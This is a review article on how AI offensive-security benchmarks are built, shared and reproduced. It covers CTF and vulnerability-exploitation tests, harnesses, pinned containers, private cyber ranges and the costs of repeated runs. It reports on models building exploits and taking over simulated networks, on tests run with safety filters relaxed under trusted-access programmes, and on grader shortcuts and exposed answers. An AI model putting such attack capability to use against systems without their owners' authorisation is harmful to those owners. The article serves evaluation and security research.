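# Reproducibility and openness of evaluation in AI offensive-security research

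## The parts of an offensive-security evaluation

An offensive-security evaluation tests how well an AI system finds or exploits weaknesses in software or networks, using targets the testers set up for the purpose. AI developers report such tests when they release a model, governments use them to judge risk, and academic groups use them to compare systems. These groups disclose different amounts. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's department for innovation and industry, attributes this to their different roles and interests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call from the US standards agency for comments by March 2026, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

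Most published tests use one of two kinds of target. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle that the solver finishes by recovering a secret string, the flag. A known vulnerability is a flaw in real software that someone has already disclosed, usually with a public identifier (a CVE number) and a fix. Given a known vulnerability, the AI system may have to reproduce it, which means producing an input that triggers the flaw. Or it may have to build an exploit, which turns the flaw into something an attacker could use, such as running code without permission. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, sorts its tests along the same lines. Six tests recur in the literature:

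- InterCode-CTF, part of *InterCode*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023): 100 CTF tasks from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level.
- *NYU CTF Bench*, by Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024): 200 CTF tasks from the yearly competitions of New York University.
- *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024): 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four competitions.
- *CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025): 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, which the agent must reproduce from a written description and the unpatched code.
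- *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026): 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, which the agent must extend into a working exploit.
- *ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley (2026): 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, with a grade for how far towards a full exploit the agent gets.

### One attempt from start to finish

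One example is an easy task from the 2023 qualifying round in NYU CTF Bench. The solver gets a text file of seemingly random numbers from someone who insists it is a QR code, and has to turn the numbers back into a picture and read it.

Before the attempt begins, the testers' software starts a container, a sealed-off computing environment that has its own files and tools and that the testers can discard and recreate. The software then looks up the task's record. Shao and colleagues keep one record per task, holding its name, description, list of files, any network address and the correct flag. The model sees all of these except the flag.

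A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, carries out its actions and manages its context (the text it receives at each step). Most evaluations score the model and harness together, as an agent system. A harness can have very few tools. For InterCode-CTF, *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes only two, one that runs a command inside the container and one that submits a flag.

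The attempt itself is a loop, which Zhang and colleagues write as three operations at each time step t:

rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

The model takes its memory m and writes a response r, which contains an action a. The harness carries out that action in the environment, whose state changes from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, and returns an observation o. The harness then adds the response and the observation to the memory, and the loop repeats. In the QR task, the first action might be to list the files, and the observation would be a single file name. A later action might draw the numbers as black and white squares. The harness determines how much of this history stays in memory. Cybench's harness keeps the opening prompt and the last three rounds, so in a long attempt the model no longer has access to the early steps.

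The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget, which is the limit on turns, time or money for one attempt. Cybench limits the number of rounds. ExploitGym allows two hours in its main experiments. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each consisting of one round of model thinking plus one tool call.

The grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, determines whether the attempt succeeded. A very simple program can grade a CTF task. In InterCode-CTF, according to *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), the agent submits its flag to a checking tool, and the evaluator returns a reward based on whether the flag is correct. After a wrong flag, the agent can try again or stop.

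The attempt produces a trace, the full record of what the agent did and observed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this record a transcript and a single attempt a trial. Its engineers run several trials per task because a model's output changes from run to run.

### Six parts that can be open or private

Each part of an offensive-security evaluation can be open or private independently of the others. A part is open if anyone can obtain and use it without asking its owner, and private if only the owner or people the owner has approved can do so.

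| Part | Open | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and environments | Anyone can download the task files and run the target from them | Outsiders have only a description, or can reach the target only on the owner's servers |
| Answers and graders | Anyone can read the correct answers and run the check | Only the owner knows the answers or can run the check |
| Harness | Anyone can download the code, prompts and settings | Outsiders know the harness only by name or description |
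| Model | Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produced | The developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines |
| Traces | Anyone can read the full record of each attempt | The testers publish only scores or excerpts |
| Training data | Anyone can download the examples used to train the model | The developer withholds them |

Real cases often fall between the two columns. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers and sorted their task sets into three grades. "Released" tasks can be downloaded. "Documented" tasks cannot, but the paper names the vulnerabilities, so another team could rebuild them. "Coarse" documentation gives only broad categories of weakness, too little to rebuild the tasks. Several CTF websites let anyone attempt their puzzles but publish no instructions for building them,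 so a researcher cannot set up a local copy. Happe and Cito count picoCTF among these, and the InterCode-CTF package is useful partly because it puts picoCTF tasks into containers that other teams can run.

An answer can be public and still be hidden from the agent during a test. NYU CTF Bench publishes its flags in the downloadable task records, but the harness keeps them from the model. Cybench sometimes gives the agent a copy of the target's source files with a dummy flag and keeps the real flag on a separate server. When this separation fails, the task has an exposed answer, meaning a flag or solution that the agent can read in the test environment without carrying out the intended attack.

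Researchers can also publish a grader without its answers. *CTF Archive* (2025), which describes a collection of old competition puzzles, does this for some tasks by storing only a hash of the flag. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program can compare with the hash of a submitted answer. ExploitGym instead generates a new flag for each target environment, so the published files contain no flag that would be useful to memorise.

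Grading takes more steps when the task involves a known vulnerability. CyberGym, which uses no flag, runs the agent's input on the program before and after the fix and counts a success if only the unfixed version crashes. Anyone with both versions can repeat that check. ExploitGym adds a second stage in which an AI agent reads the trace and judges whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. That stage depends on particular models, so an outsider needs access to them as well as the grading code to grade in the same way.

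A harness can be usable without being fully open. ExploitGym pairs most of its models with their developers' own coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and lists the version numbers. These tools have their own prompts and context management, which the vendor can change between versions. Lee and Brumley instead wrote one small program to run every model in their main comparison, because the choice of harness can change a score.

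Private models are either publicly deployed or restricted, and the difference matters for checking results. The developer of a publicly deployed model keeps the weights but sells access to almost anyone, while a restricted model is available only to people the developer has chosen. One route to restricted access is a trusted-access programme, through which a developer gives vetted users models with fewer cyber restrictions. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran ExploitGym under two such programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so that safety filters would not hide what the models could do. A reader with an ordinary account for the same model would therefore be testing under different conditions.

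Training data is the part of an evaluation furthest from the attempt itself, and a developer can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. The training data matters because it may contain the test tasks or their solutions, a problem called contamination. A successful trace becomes a training trajectory when someone uses it to train a model, and work such as *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trains agents on CTF tasks in containers. Releasing traces can therefore help readers check one evaluation and also add to the training data of models tested in the next.

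### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable

Researchers use several words for getting a result a second time. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, distinguishes three senses in its guidance for reviewers, *Artifact Review and Badging*. The definitions depend on who does the work and whose artifacts they use. An artifact is a digital object, such as software, scripts or data, that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated.

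A result is repeatable when the same team can obtain it again with its own set-up. It is reproducible when a different team can obtain it with the original team's artifacts, and replicable when a different team can obtain it with artifacts it developed completely independently.

Cybench is a convenient example because its code and data are public. Zhang and colleagues found that the time the first human team needed to solve a task was a strong indicator of whether an AI agent would solve it. The finding is repeatable if they run the same agents on the same 40 tasks again and see the same pattern. It is reproducible if another university can download the tasks and harness, call the same models and see that pattern too. To replicate it, that university would have to collect other competition puzzles with known human solving times, write its own harness and find the same relation. A successful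 replication is stronger evidence that the relation holds generally, because it rules out a quirk of those 40 tasks as the cause. A failed replication is harder to interpret, since almost anything could have caused the difference.

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, version 1.0 (2020), requires a second result to agree with the first within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. Some tolerance is unavoidable for agents whose behaviour varies from run to run.

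Older papers may use "reproduced" and "replicated" in the opposite senses, because ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). The two are also harder to tell apart in practice than the definitions suggest. ACM's version 1.0 rules had a badge, then called "Results Replicated", for results that a second team had obtained using the authors' artifacts "in part". Plenty of work on InterCode-CTF fits that description. For example, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) used the original tasks with a modified copy of the harness and excluded some tasks as unsolvable.

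### Public tasks and a private model

ExploitBench is hard to classify under these definitions. Lee and Brumley released the code, the containers, and the transcripts of the eight publicly deployed models they tested. They accessed the ninth model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, under a collaboration agreement, and it was the only one to build complete exploits for more than one vulnerability.

The authors could repeat their own work. They ran each combination of model and vulnerability three times, and kept two further runs of the Anthropic models as a reliability check. Another team with enough money can reproduce the tests of the eight deployed models by starting the same containers, running the models for the same 300 turns and comparing the results, but it cannot do this for Mythos Preview unless Anthropic agrees.

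ACM borrowed its vocabulary from the science of physical measurement. In those terms, the tasks, harness and grader are the measuring instrument, and the model is the object they measure. Outsiders have the instrument but not the model. They can read the grader's code, try to fool it, and check whether it grades other models as the paper describes. They cannot confirm that Mythos Preview did what the paper reports, particularly because the released transcripts leave that model out.

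Artifact review might not reveal the gap. ACM's version 1.0 rules let a package count as complete without proprietary artifacts if the authors document what is missing and how to obtain it. If a model is available only by private agreement, the authors may have no useful instructions to give.

A team replicating a finding about a particular model can build its own materials, but it still needs that model. ExploitGym comes close to a replication. It has its own tasks and grader, and its tests also included Mythos Preview, which again came first, though with a much smaller lead over OpenAI's publicly deployed GPT-5.5. The smaller lead is unsurprising because ExploitGym's main runs switched off standard defences and used different harnesses. Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview experiments itself, so the developer was still involved where an outside check would have mattered most.

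Lee and Brumley also argue that complete exploits are possible on these tasks within 300 turns. Other teams could confirm this without access to Mythos Preview if a later model, open or publicly deployed, produced such exploits within that limit. That would not make the reported result for Mythos Preview any more certain.

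## What it takes to repeat a published result

To reproduce a result, a second team needs the original tasks in working order, the same model and harness, the settings, and enough money to run everything more than once. Happe and Cito show how often work published up to May 2025 supplied these things. They searched Google Scholar for surveys of language models in offensive security, took the papers those surveys covered, and followed links from them to others. They kept English-language papers from 2023 onwards that describe building a system for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and trying it on a documented set of targets. This gave them 19 papers on 18 prototypes, because two papers cover the same work at New York University.

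### What the papers released and reported

The review's overview table grades 13 of the 18 task sets as released, two as documented and two as coarse. The remaining system, VulnBot, reused two other groups' tests. The review's text counts three coarse sets, but the table lists two. Seven of the 13 released sets reuse existing CTF puzzles or training machines. Most of these were already public, though some are behind a paywall.

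According to the text, researchers ran each model between one and six times, with a median of five. The tables list one system, RapidPen, at ten runs, and the mean of 4.6 that Happe and Cito report only works out if the ten counts. Four systems have no number of runs at all. Their tables give these totals for what the papers reported:

| Reported item | Prototypes (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 18 |
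| Number of runs per model | 14 |
| Cost in dollars | 10 |
| Limit on steps or time | 9 |
| Number of commands the agent ran | 9 |
| Number of invalid commands | 7 |
| Progress through intermediate steps | 6 |

Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps. They took both figures from the averages in the papers they reviewed, so the figures reflect common practice rather than a calculation of how many runs a reliable result needs.

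A later audit, *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026), tested whether the released material works. Chen searched for papers from January 2023 to August 2026 in which language models or agents reproduce, exploit or repair real vulnerabilities, and found 104. Of these, 59 (57%) still had publicly accessible code or data. Two other links worked when Chen first checked them but expired before the download, because they pointed to a site that hosts anonymous copies during peer review.

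Chen then ran the material from 18 of the 59 papers, a different set from the 18 prototypes in the earlier review. Ten completed their stated workflow without changes, and one more did so after Chen installed missing packages. Seven failed, including PentestGPT, AutoPT and VulnBot. Happe and Cito grade the task sets for PentestGPT and AutoPT as released, so a team could have obtained the tasks and still been unable to run either system. Common causes of failure were a missing list of required packages and a dependence on outside services or datasets. Chen allowed only small repairs to the computing environment, so more extensive repairs might have got some of the seven running.

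Agent tests in general have similar gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclose about the runs behind their results. Eight papers on agent tests averaged 0.38, while four papers on older tests without agents averaged 0.66. The paper also describes two teams that reported conflicting scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. One team used the official harness and the other used its own. The official harness's version label had meanwhile changed, so readers could not easily tell which version the first team had run.

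### Targets that change or disappear

Some of the released tasks run on commercial training sites. RapidPen's only target and part of PentestGPT's set come from HackTheBox, which hosts its machines on its own servers and restricts retired ones to paying users. Happe and Cito warn that such platforms do not guarantee stable software versions. A second team may therefore attack a machine with the same name but different software, and could not check this without build instructions. Happe and Cito recommend that authors make the targets, or instructions for building them, available offline.

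Results on a downloadable machine can also be hard to compare if nobody has fully documented its flaws. PenHeal tests its system on Metasploitable 2, a virtual machine full of deliberate flaws, and counts ten vulnerabilities, but public walk-throughs show other kinds of attack that also work. Two teams could attack identical copies, find the same flaws and report different percentages because they divided by different totals.

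Downloadable tasks can also stop working over time. Authors often publish a container as a recipe that lists a base system, packages to install and a vulnerable program to copy in. Each rebuild downloads these again. If a package has changed, the program may behave differently, and if the package has moved, the build fails. Lee and Brumley call this dependency drift and write that it made it difficult to faithfully rebuild CyberGym and ARVO, an earlier collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Drift is a particular problem for security tests because a newer library can change how a flaw appears or break an exploit that used to work.

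To prevent this in ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley pinned every source of drift they could identify, meaning that they fixed each dependency to one exact version:

- **Base image.** The environments start from a copy of the Debian operating system. The recipe identifies it by a digest, which is a hash of its contents, because an ordinary name can later point to a different image.
- **Packages.** Debian packages come from an archive that keeps dated snapshots of the whole collection, and every build uses the same date.
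- **Source code.** V8, its build tools and every project in V8's own list of dependencies stay fixed at the date of the original experiment.

A rebuild several years later should then use software versions within a day of the original's, provided the snapshot archive and the source-code servers are still online. The authors also published the finished containers, which avoid that problem but take up about 80 GB each uncompressed.

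Other software may have no dated archive. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes new targets in the format of CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks on vulnerable web applications. Its build files download each application from a fixed web address and, where the source provides a hash, use it to check that the file hasn't changed. The hash can't be used to recover a file that has been deleted.

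Chen also measured the effect of drift on individual tasks, using 102 vulnerability reproductions that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino published in 2025. Chen's pilot covered 20 of them, including ten that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino had marked as successful. Only three of those ten showed any sign of the vulnerability on a clean system. Most failures came from dead package addresses, exploits that would not compile, or defects in the published files. Three further cases worked after Chen changed one to three lines in the build files, mainly to point them at Debian's archive.

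In 58 of the 102 cases in this set, the script named a different vulnerability from the folder that contained it, a problem unrelated to age. At least some of those scripts also tested the wrong flaw, so a second team could run one without errors and still not repeat the stated result.

### One name, several test sets

When teams separately repair a shared test set, they can end up with different tests under the same name. The XBOW validation benchmarks are the clearest example. XBOW, which develops automated penetration testing, released them in November 2024. Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the company gave several penetration-testing firms a list of vulnerability types and let them design the tasks. The result was 104 small web applications, each with a hidden flag.

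Within a year, many of the containers in XBOW's benchmark no longer built. For *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) had to repair 43 of the 104 by hand because they relied on outdated software. They planned to send their fixes back to XBOW. According to 0sec's *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification*, 39 of the 104 still failed to build from XBOW's original files in April 2026. Of these, 36 failed because Debian had moved the packages for an old release to its archive and the build files still used the former address.

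The company 0sec tests its own agent, pwnkit, on these tasks, so it has an interest in how others report their scores. Its count is still plausible, because Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) had to repair about 40 targets in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They note that their copy is therefore "not byte-identical" to the copies used in other papers.

A repair to a build file should leave the puzzle unchanged. 0sec distinguishes XBOW's original from a public copy that changes only build files, and from copies that vendors maintain for themselves. It says vendors often change the puzzles too, for example by renaming variables, removing comments or rewriting hints. The extent of these changes is uncertain because the post does not go through any vendor's copy file by file. ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* confirms that one vendor made its own copy to test code-scanning products.

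Even a small repair can decide whether a task is solvable. pwnkit's *XBEN-099 root cause investigation* compares two copies of one challenge. The public repaired copy builds but keeps a fault that can stop the application from starting properly. The copy for Shannon, a rival product, contains a change that makes the challenge run. The same agent could therefore fail the task on the public copy and pass it on Shannon's.

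The choice of benchmark copy also affects the denominator. On XBOW's original files, 0sec's agent solved 45 tasks, which is 43% of all 104 or 69% of the 65 that would build. On the public repaired copy, 0sec reports 91 of 104, or 88%. Part of that increase comes from extra attempts, because the 91 includes every task the agent solved at least once across dozens of runs with varying settings. The reporting rules therefore affect the score, and the effect of the repairs cannot be isolated from this comparison.

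Some researchers use only part of the set. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) uses 30 of the challenges, which its authors first solved by hand so they could check an agent's intermediate steps. The score for another system, Red-MIRROR, covers a selection of 50.

Results from all these variants tend to appear together in comparison tables. In *Mako*, Narisetty and Kore (2026) present a commercial agent that solved all 104 tasks and compare its score with those of six other systems and three sets of human testers. Their table marks which systems could read the applications' source code but has no column for the copy of the tests used or the number of attempts. They state that, for their own runs, they changed only build and network settings.

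Version numbers make such changes easier to follow because readers can look up which rule applied. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports results on version 2.1 of CVE-Bench and explains how it differs from earlier versions. The original grader accepted a shortcut on one type of task, and success rates fell by 10% after the maintainers blocked it. Version 2.0 included fixes for problems of this kind. Version 2.1 stopped counting an arbitrary file upload as a success and required the agent to run code on the target instead. For XBOW, the equivalent of a version number is the address of the copy and its commit, an identifier for one exact state of a set of files.

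### Settings, models and human baselines

A team with the right targets still has to run the agent the same way. Half of the prototypes in Happe and Cito's review came with no limit on steps or time, so a second team would have to guess when to stop. Happe and Cito also ask authors to state the model's configuration, including its temperature, which controls how random the output is.

Recent papers still leave out settings that matter. Narisetty and Kore's agent starts each task with a cheap model and switches to a stronger one if it has used 70% of its turns without a confirmed finding. The authors did not log which model handled each turn, so they cannot tell which tasks needed the stronger one. They also report a limit of 25 turns for these runs but a longest successful attempt of 40 turns, so the actual limit is unclear.

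Full reporting can fit in a short list. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) lists the exact model names sent to each provider, the software versions, the code, the target's configuration and the logs of all 400 runs. The authors deposited the files in Zenodo, a public research archive.

Teams that keep their logs only on a commercial service can lose the evidence for their own results. 0sec had reported solving 91 XBOW tasks without access to source code. When the company recounted from the run files it still had, it could support only 74. The company says the older figure is not necessarily false, but nobody can now reconstruct it in full.

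Models also change and disappear. The 400-run study lists one model as claude-sonnet-4-20250514, where the date identifies a single version. It lists another as gpt-4o-mini, an undated name that the developer can reassign to a newer version. If a model's weights are private, outsiders cannot run even an exactly named version once the developer retires it. Eight of the 18 prototypes in Happe and Cito's review used only models with private weights. PentestGPT, for example, tested Google's Bard, which Google has since replaced with Gemini, so nobody outside Google can repeat that part of the experiment.

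An open-weight model remains available as long as someone keeps a copy, which is a good reason to include at least one, as the reviewers advise. A newer model from the same developer is a poor substitute for one that has been withdrawn. When Dhakal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in the same harness, the average score on the XBOW tasks rose from 67% to 80%. They also doubled the spending limit per task, so the new model may not explain the whole increase, but a team forced to use it would clearly be measuring something different.

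Many papers claim that a new system beats a baseline, so a team repeating the result has to repeat the baseline too. Happe and Cito consider human baselines inherently impossible to reproduce. Narisetty and Kore's table illustrates how much a human baseline depends on the tester. A tester with 20 years' experience solved about 85% of the XBOW tasks in 40 hours, and a less senior tester solved about 59%.

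People can also affect baselines that look automatic. Five of the reviewed papers compared their systems with PentestGPT, which relies on a person to carry out its suggestions and report the results, so its score partly reflects that person's choices. David and Gervais wanted to run their own agent on PentestGPT's tests, but the repository was unavailable.

A conventional scanner is a more stable baseline if the paper reports its configuration. ZAP, a common web application scanner, stops after one minute by default in its baseline mode. Happe and Cito consider that too short for adequate coverage, so ZAP is a weak point of comparison in this mode.

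### How many runs, and what they cost

Agents vary from run to run, so one success or failure says little about how often an agent can solve a task. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs, the number that Happe and Cito recommend as a minimum. The observed success rate p is 0.6 and the number of runs n is 5. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample, has these two ends:

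[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The interval is then 0.557 ± 0.326, so the data are compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 88%. If a second team runs the same agent five times and succeeds once, its interval is about 4% to 62%. Both results could easily come from the same underlying rate, even though they look different.

The interval narrows slowly with more runs. Six successes in ten runs give an interval of 31% to 83%, which matches the one Chen reports for six in ten. With 54 successes in 90 runs, it is about 50% to 70%. Five runs can show that an agent sometimes solves a task, but they are far too few to estimate how often.

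This calculation applies to a single task and assumes that the runs are independent. A total over many tasks is steadier, but it can hide a lot of variation in individual tasks. Dhakal and colleagues ran the same agent twice on all 104 XBOW tasks, and it solved 70 each time. It solved 59 of the tasks in both runs and 22 in only one. A second team might therefore match the published total and still get different results on about a fifth of the tasks. Whether that counts as a successful repetition depends on whether the original claim concerned the total or particular tasks.

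The second team must also count successes the same way. Many papers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. For k independent attempts with success rate p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A task that the agent solves 30% of the time has a 66% chance of counting as solved after three attempts and a 97% chance after ten. In the two XBOW passes just described, the agent scored 70 on each pass alone and 81 when success in either pass counted.

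ExploitBench's main results use the best of three runs, which means that a full repetition needs three runs on each of its 41 vulnerabilities, or 123 attempts per model. Lee and Brumley report a mean cost of $203.93 per attempt for Mythos Preview and $29.56 for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest publicly deployed model in the comparison:

- Mythos Preview: 123 × $203.93 ≈ $25,100
- Opus 4.7: 123 × $29.56 ≈ $3,600

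Calculated the same way, one repetition for all eight publicly deployed models costs about $19,400, which is less than one repetition for Mythos Preview alone. The two cheapest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7, cost about $100 each. These figures cover only the main condition and exclude staff time and the machines that run the containers.

Another team could also pay more for the same work. Lee and Brumley connected directly to each model's provider, which let the providers reuse almost all the text already processed in earlier turns. When they tried an intermediary service, it reused none of that text. Connecting directly halved the cost without changing the scores.

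At these prices, most groups can't afford to measure success rates precisely on hard targets. At the mean cost per run for Mythos Preview, the 90 runs in the earlier example would cost about $18,400 for a single vulnerability. Tests on easier targets are much cheaper to repeat. Dhakal and colleagues spent an average of $27.71 per pass through the 104 XBOW tasks with GPT-5, so ten passes would cost less than $300.

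## Which parts are kept private, and why

Even a well-funded team cannot repeat a test if the owner withholds the tasks or the model. When the model is private, as in ExploitBench, outsiders can still examine the grader and test other models. They have nothing to test a model on if the tasks are private, even if they have access to the same model.

### Private tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has used private tasks for years. AISI (2024) described ten CTF tasks that experts had written for it, and it could be certain that none of them were in any model's training data. It now has 96 short security tasks, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The easiest are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest are for experts with ten years'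 experience.

AISI also wanted longer, more realistic tests. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that CTF tasks lack realism and complexity and provide little evidence of how an agent copes with defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore moved from adapting public CTF tasks to building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The agent must steal data from an internal database, which takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so a run that stalls partway still earns a partial score. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). This limit matters because *Measuring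 AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models kept getting further as their computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. In a later round of testing, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so these results do not establish which model is more reliable. If the test were public, any team with the money could settle the question with more runs, but it is private, so that depends on AISI.

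AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route, meaning its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and a technical report present the results, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate groups of Windows machines and accounts for corporate use, management and research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

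The agent started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research group, and the testers told it nothing else. Three OpenAI models attempted this:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
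| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, so luck does not explain the result.

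Zorz lists AISI's own caveats about the test conditions, which limit what can be concluded from the results. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for attacks. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in defences because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most real companies, the simulated one had no cloud services and no real users.

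Outsiders can read about the design, goal, costs and these caveats, but they cannot run the Zero Energy network. They could build a similar one from the description, but it might not have the same weaknesses, because nobody planted the original ones and they may depend on the exact software and settings.

Irregular, a company that evaluates the security skills of AI models, tests them on real systems instead of simulated ones. Its *FrontierCyber* describes tasks on physical phones, routers, databases and hosted software. Each task fixes the system under attack, the objective, and the agent's starting access, tools and budget. The agent finds its own route, and a hidden flag becomes visible only if the agent reaches the objective. In one task, an agent controls a phone app with no special permissions and has to get a file from the Downloads folder.

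Because nobody planted a flaw, Irregular cannot know in advance how hard a task is. It predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system and the strength of its defences, then compares the prediction with what the models achieve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
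| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly the stronger model. But both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy tasks than on Medium or Hard ones. The difficulty predictions may be poor, or the differences may be chance. Another team could investigate this if it had the tasks and the individual results.

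Even Irregular can repeat these tests only for a limited time. Once a vendor announces a flaw, finding it is no longer a discovery, and later versions of the software may not contain it. Irregular therefore dates each version of the test set, called a snapshot, and compares models only on the same snapshot at the same time. Under this rule, a June run can't be compared with a September run, even on the same snapshot, because the tasks may have become easier in the meantime.

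*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five nonpublic software environments. Four involve flaws that the authors had investigated, including some they had reported privately that had no fix at the time. The fifth is a variant of a protocol that the authors constructed. An agent had three hours to exploit or repair a flaw, and a program scored the attempt from 0 to 1. Average scores across the five environments ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 for attack and from 0 to 0.50 for repair. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three, although the two roles have different success criteria.

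The authors withhold the private source code, exploit instructions, patches, traces, private test inputs and detailed scoring rules. They replace the names of the environments and weaknesses with labels such as "ENV-A" and "Group 1". They release anonymised outcomes and the scripts that analyse them, so a reader can recalculate the paper's numerical tables and find arithmetic mistakes, but cannot rerun an attempt or check whether a score was fair. Researchers can ask for controlled access to the environments, and the authors offer to help them reproduce the whole study.

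### Private models

In ExploitBench's main condition, Mythos Preview, the only private model of the nine, built exploits that ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 V8 vulnerabilities. The eight publicly deployed models did so on none. Lee and Brumley also grade the intermediate steps, and these show where the gap opens up:

| Step reached | Mythos Preview | Best publicly deployed model |
|---|---|---|
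| Triggering the flaw | 37 of 41 | 27 (GPT-5.5) |
| Partial control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 16 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Running code | 18 | 0 |

The best deployed models could often trigger a flaw in V8 but could rarely get past the sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such a flaw. In a separate condition that used OpenAI's Codex CLI as the harness, GPT-5.5 did run code on one vulnerability.

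Outsiders cannot verify the Mythos Preview scores, but the evaluation was more independent than a developer's own test because Lee and Brumley ran the experiments themselves. Anthropic supplied credits to pay for its models but, by their account, had no part in measuring or interpreting the results.

A later result makes the Mythos Preview score more believable but does not confirm it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI obtained its highest security scores without the safeguards it applies to the released model, so an ordinary customer could not reproduce them. The tasks may also differ, because MindFort, a security vendor, describes the benchmark behind the 100% as 20 V8 vulnerabilities instead of 41.

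A private model's name can also refer to more than one version. AISI got its six successes in ten on The Last Ones with a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview than the one in its earlier reports. It notes that such updates can change its estimates.

Open-weight models may eventually make results like these easier to check. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as private-weight models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warns that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

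### Trusted access and tests without safeguards

Developers restrict a model's help with attacks mainly by training it to refuse certain requests and by running separate filters that monitor or block its use. Trusted-access programmes differ in how many of these restrictions they relax.

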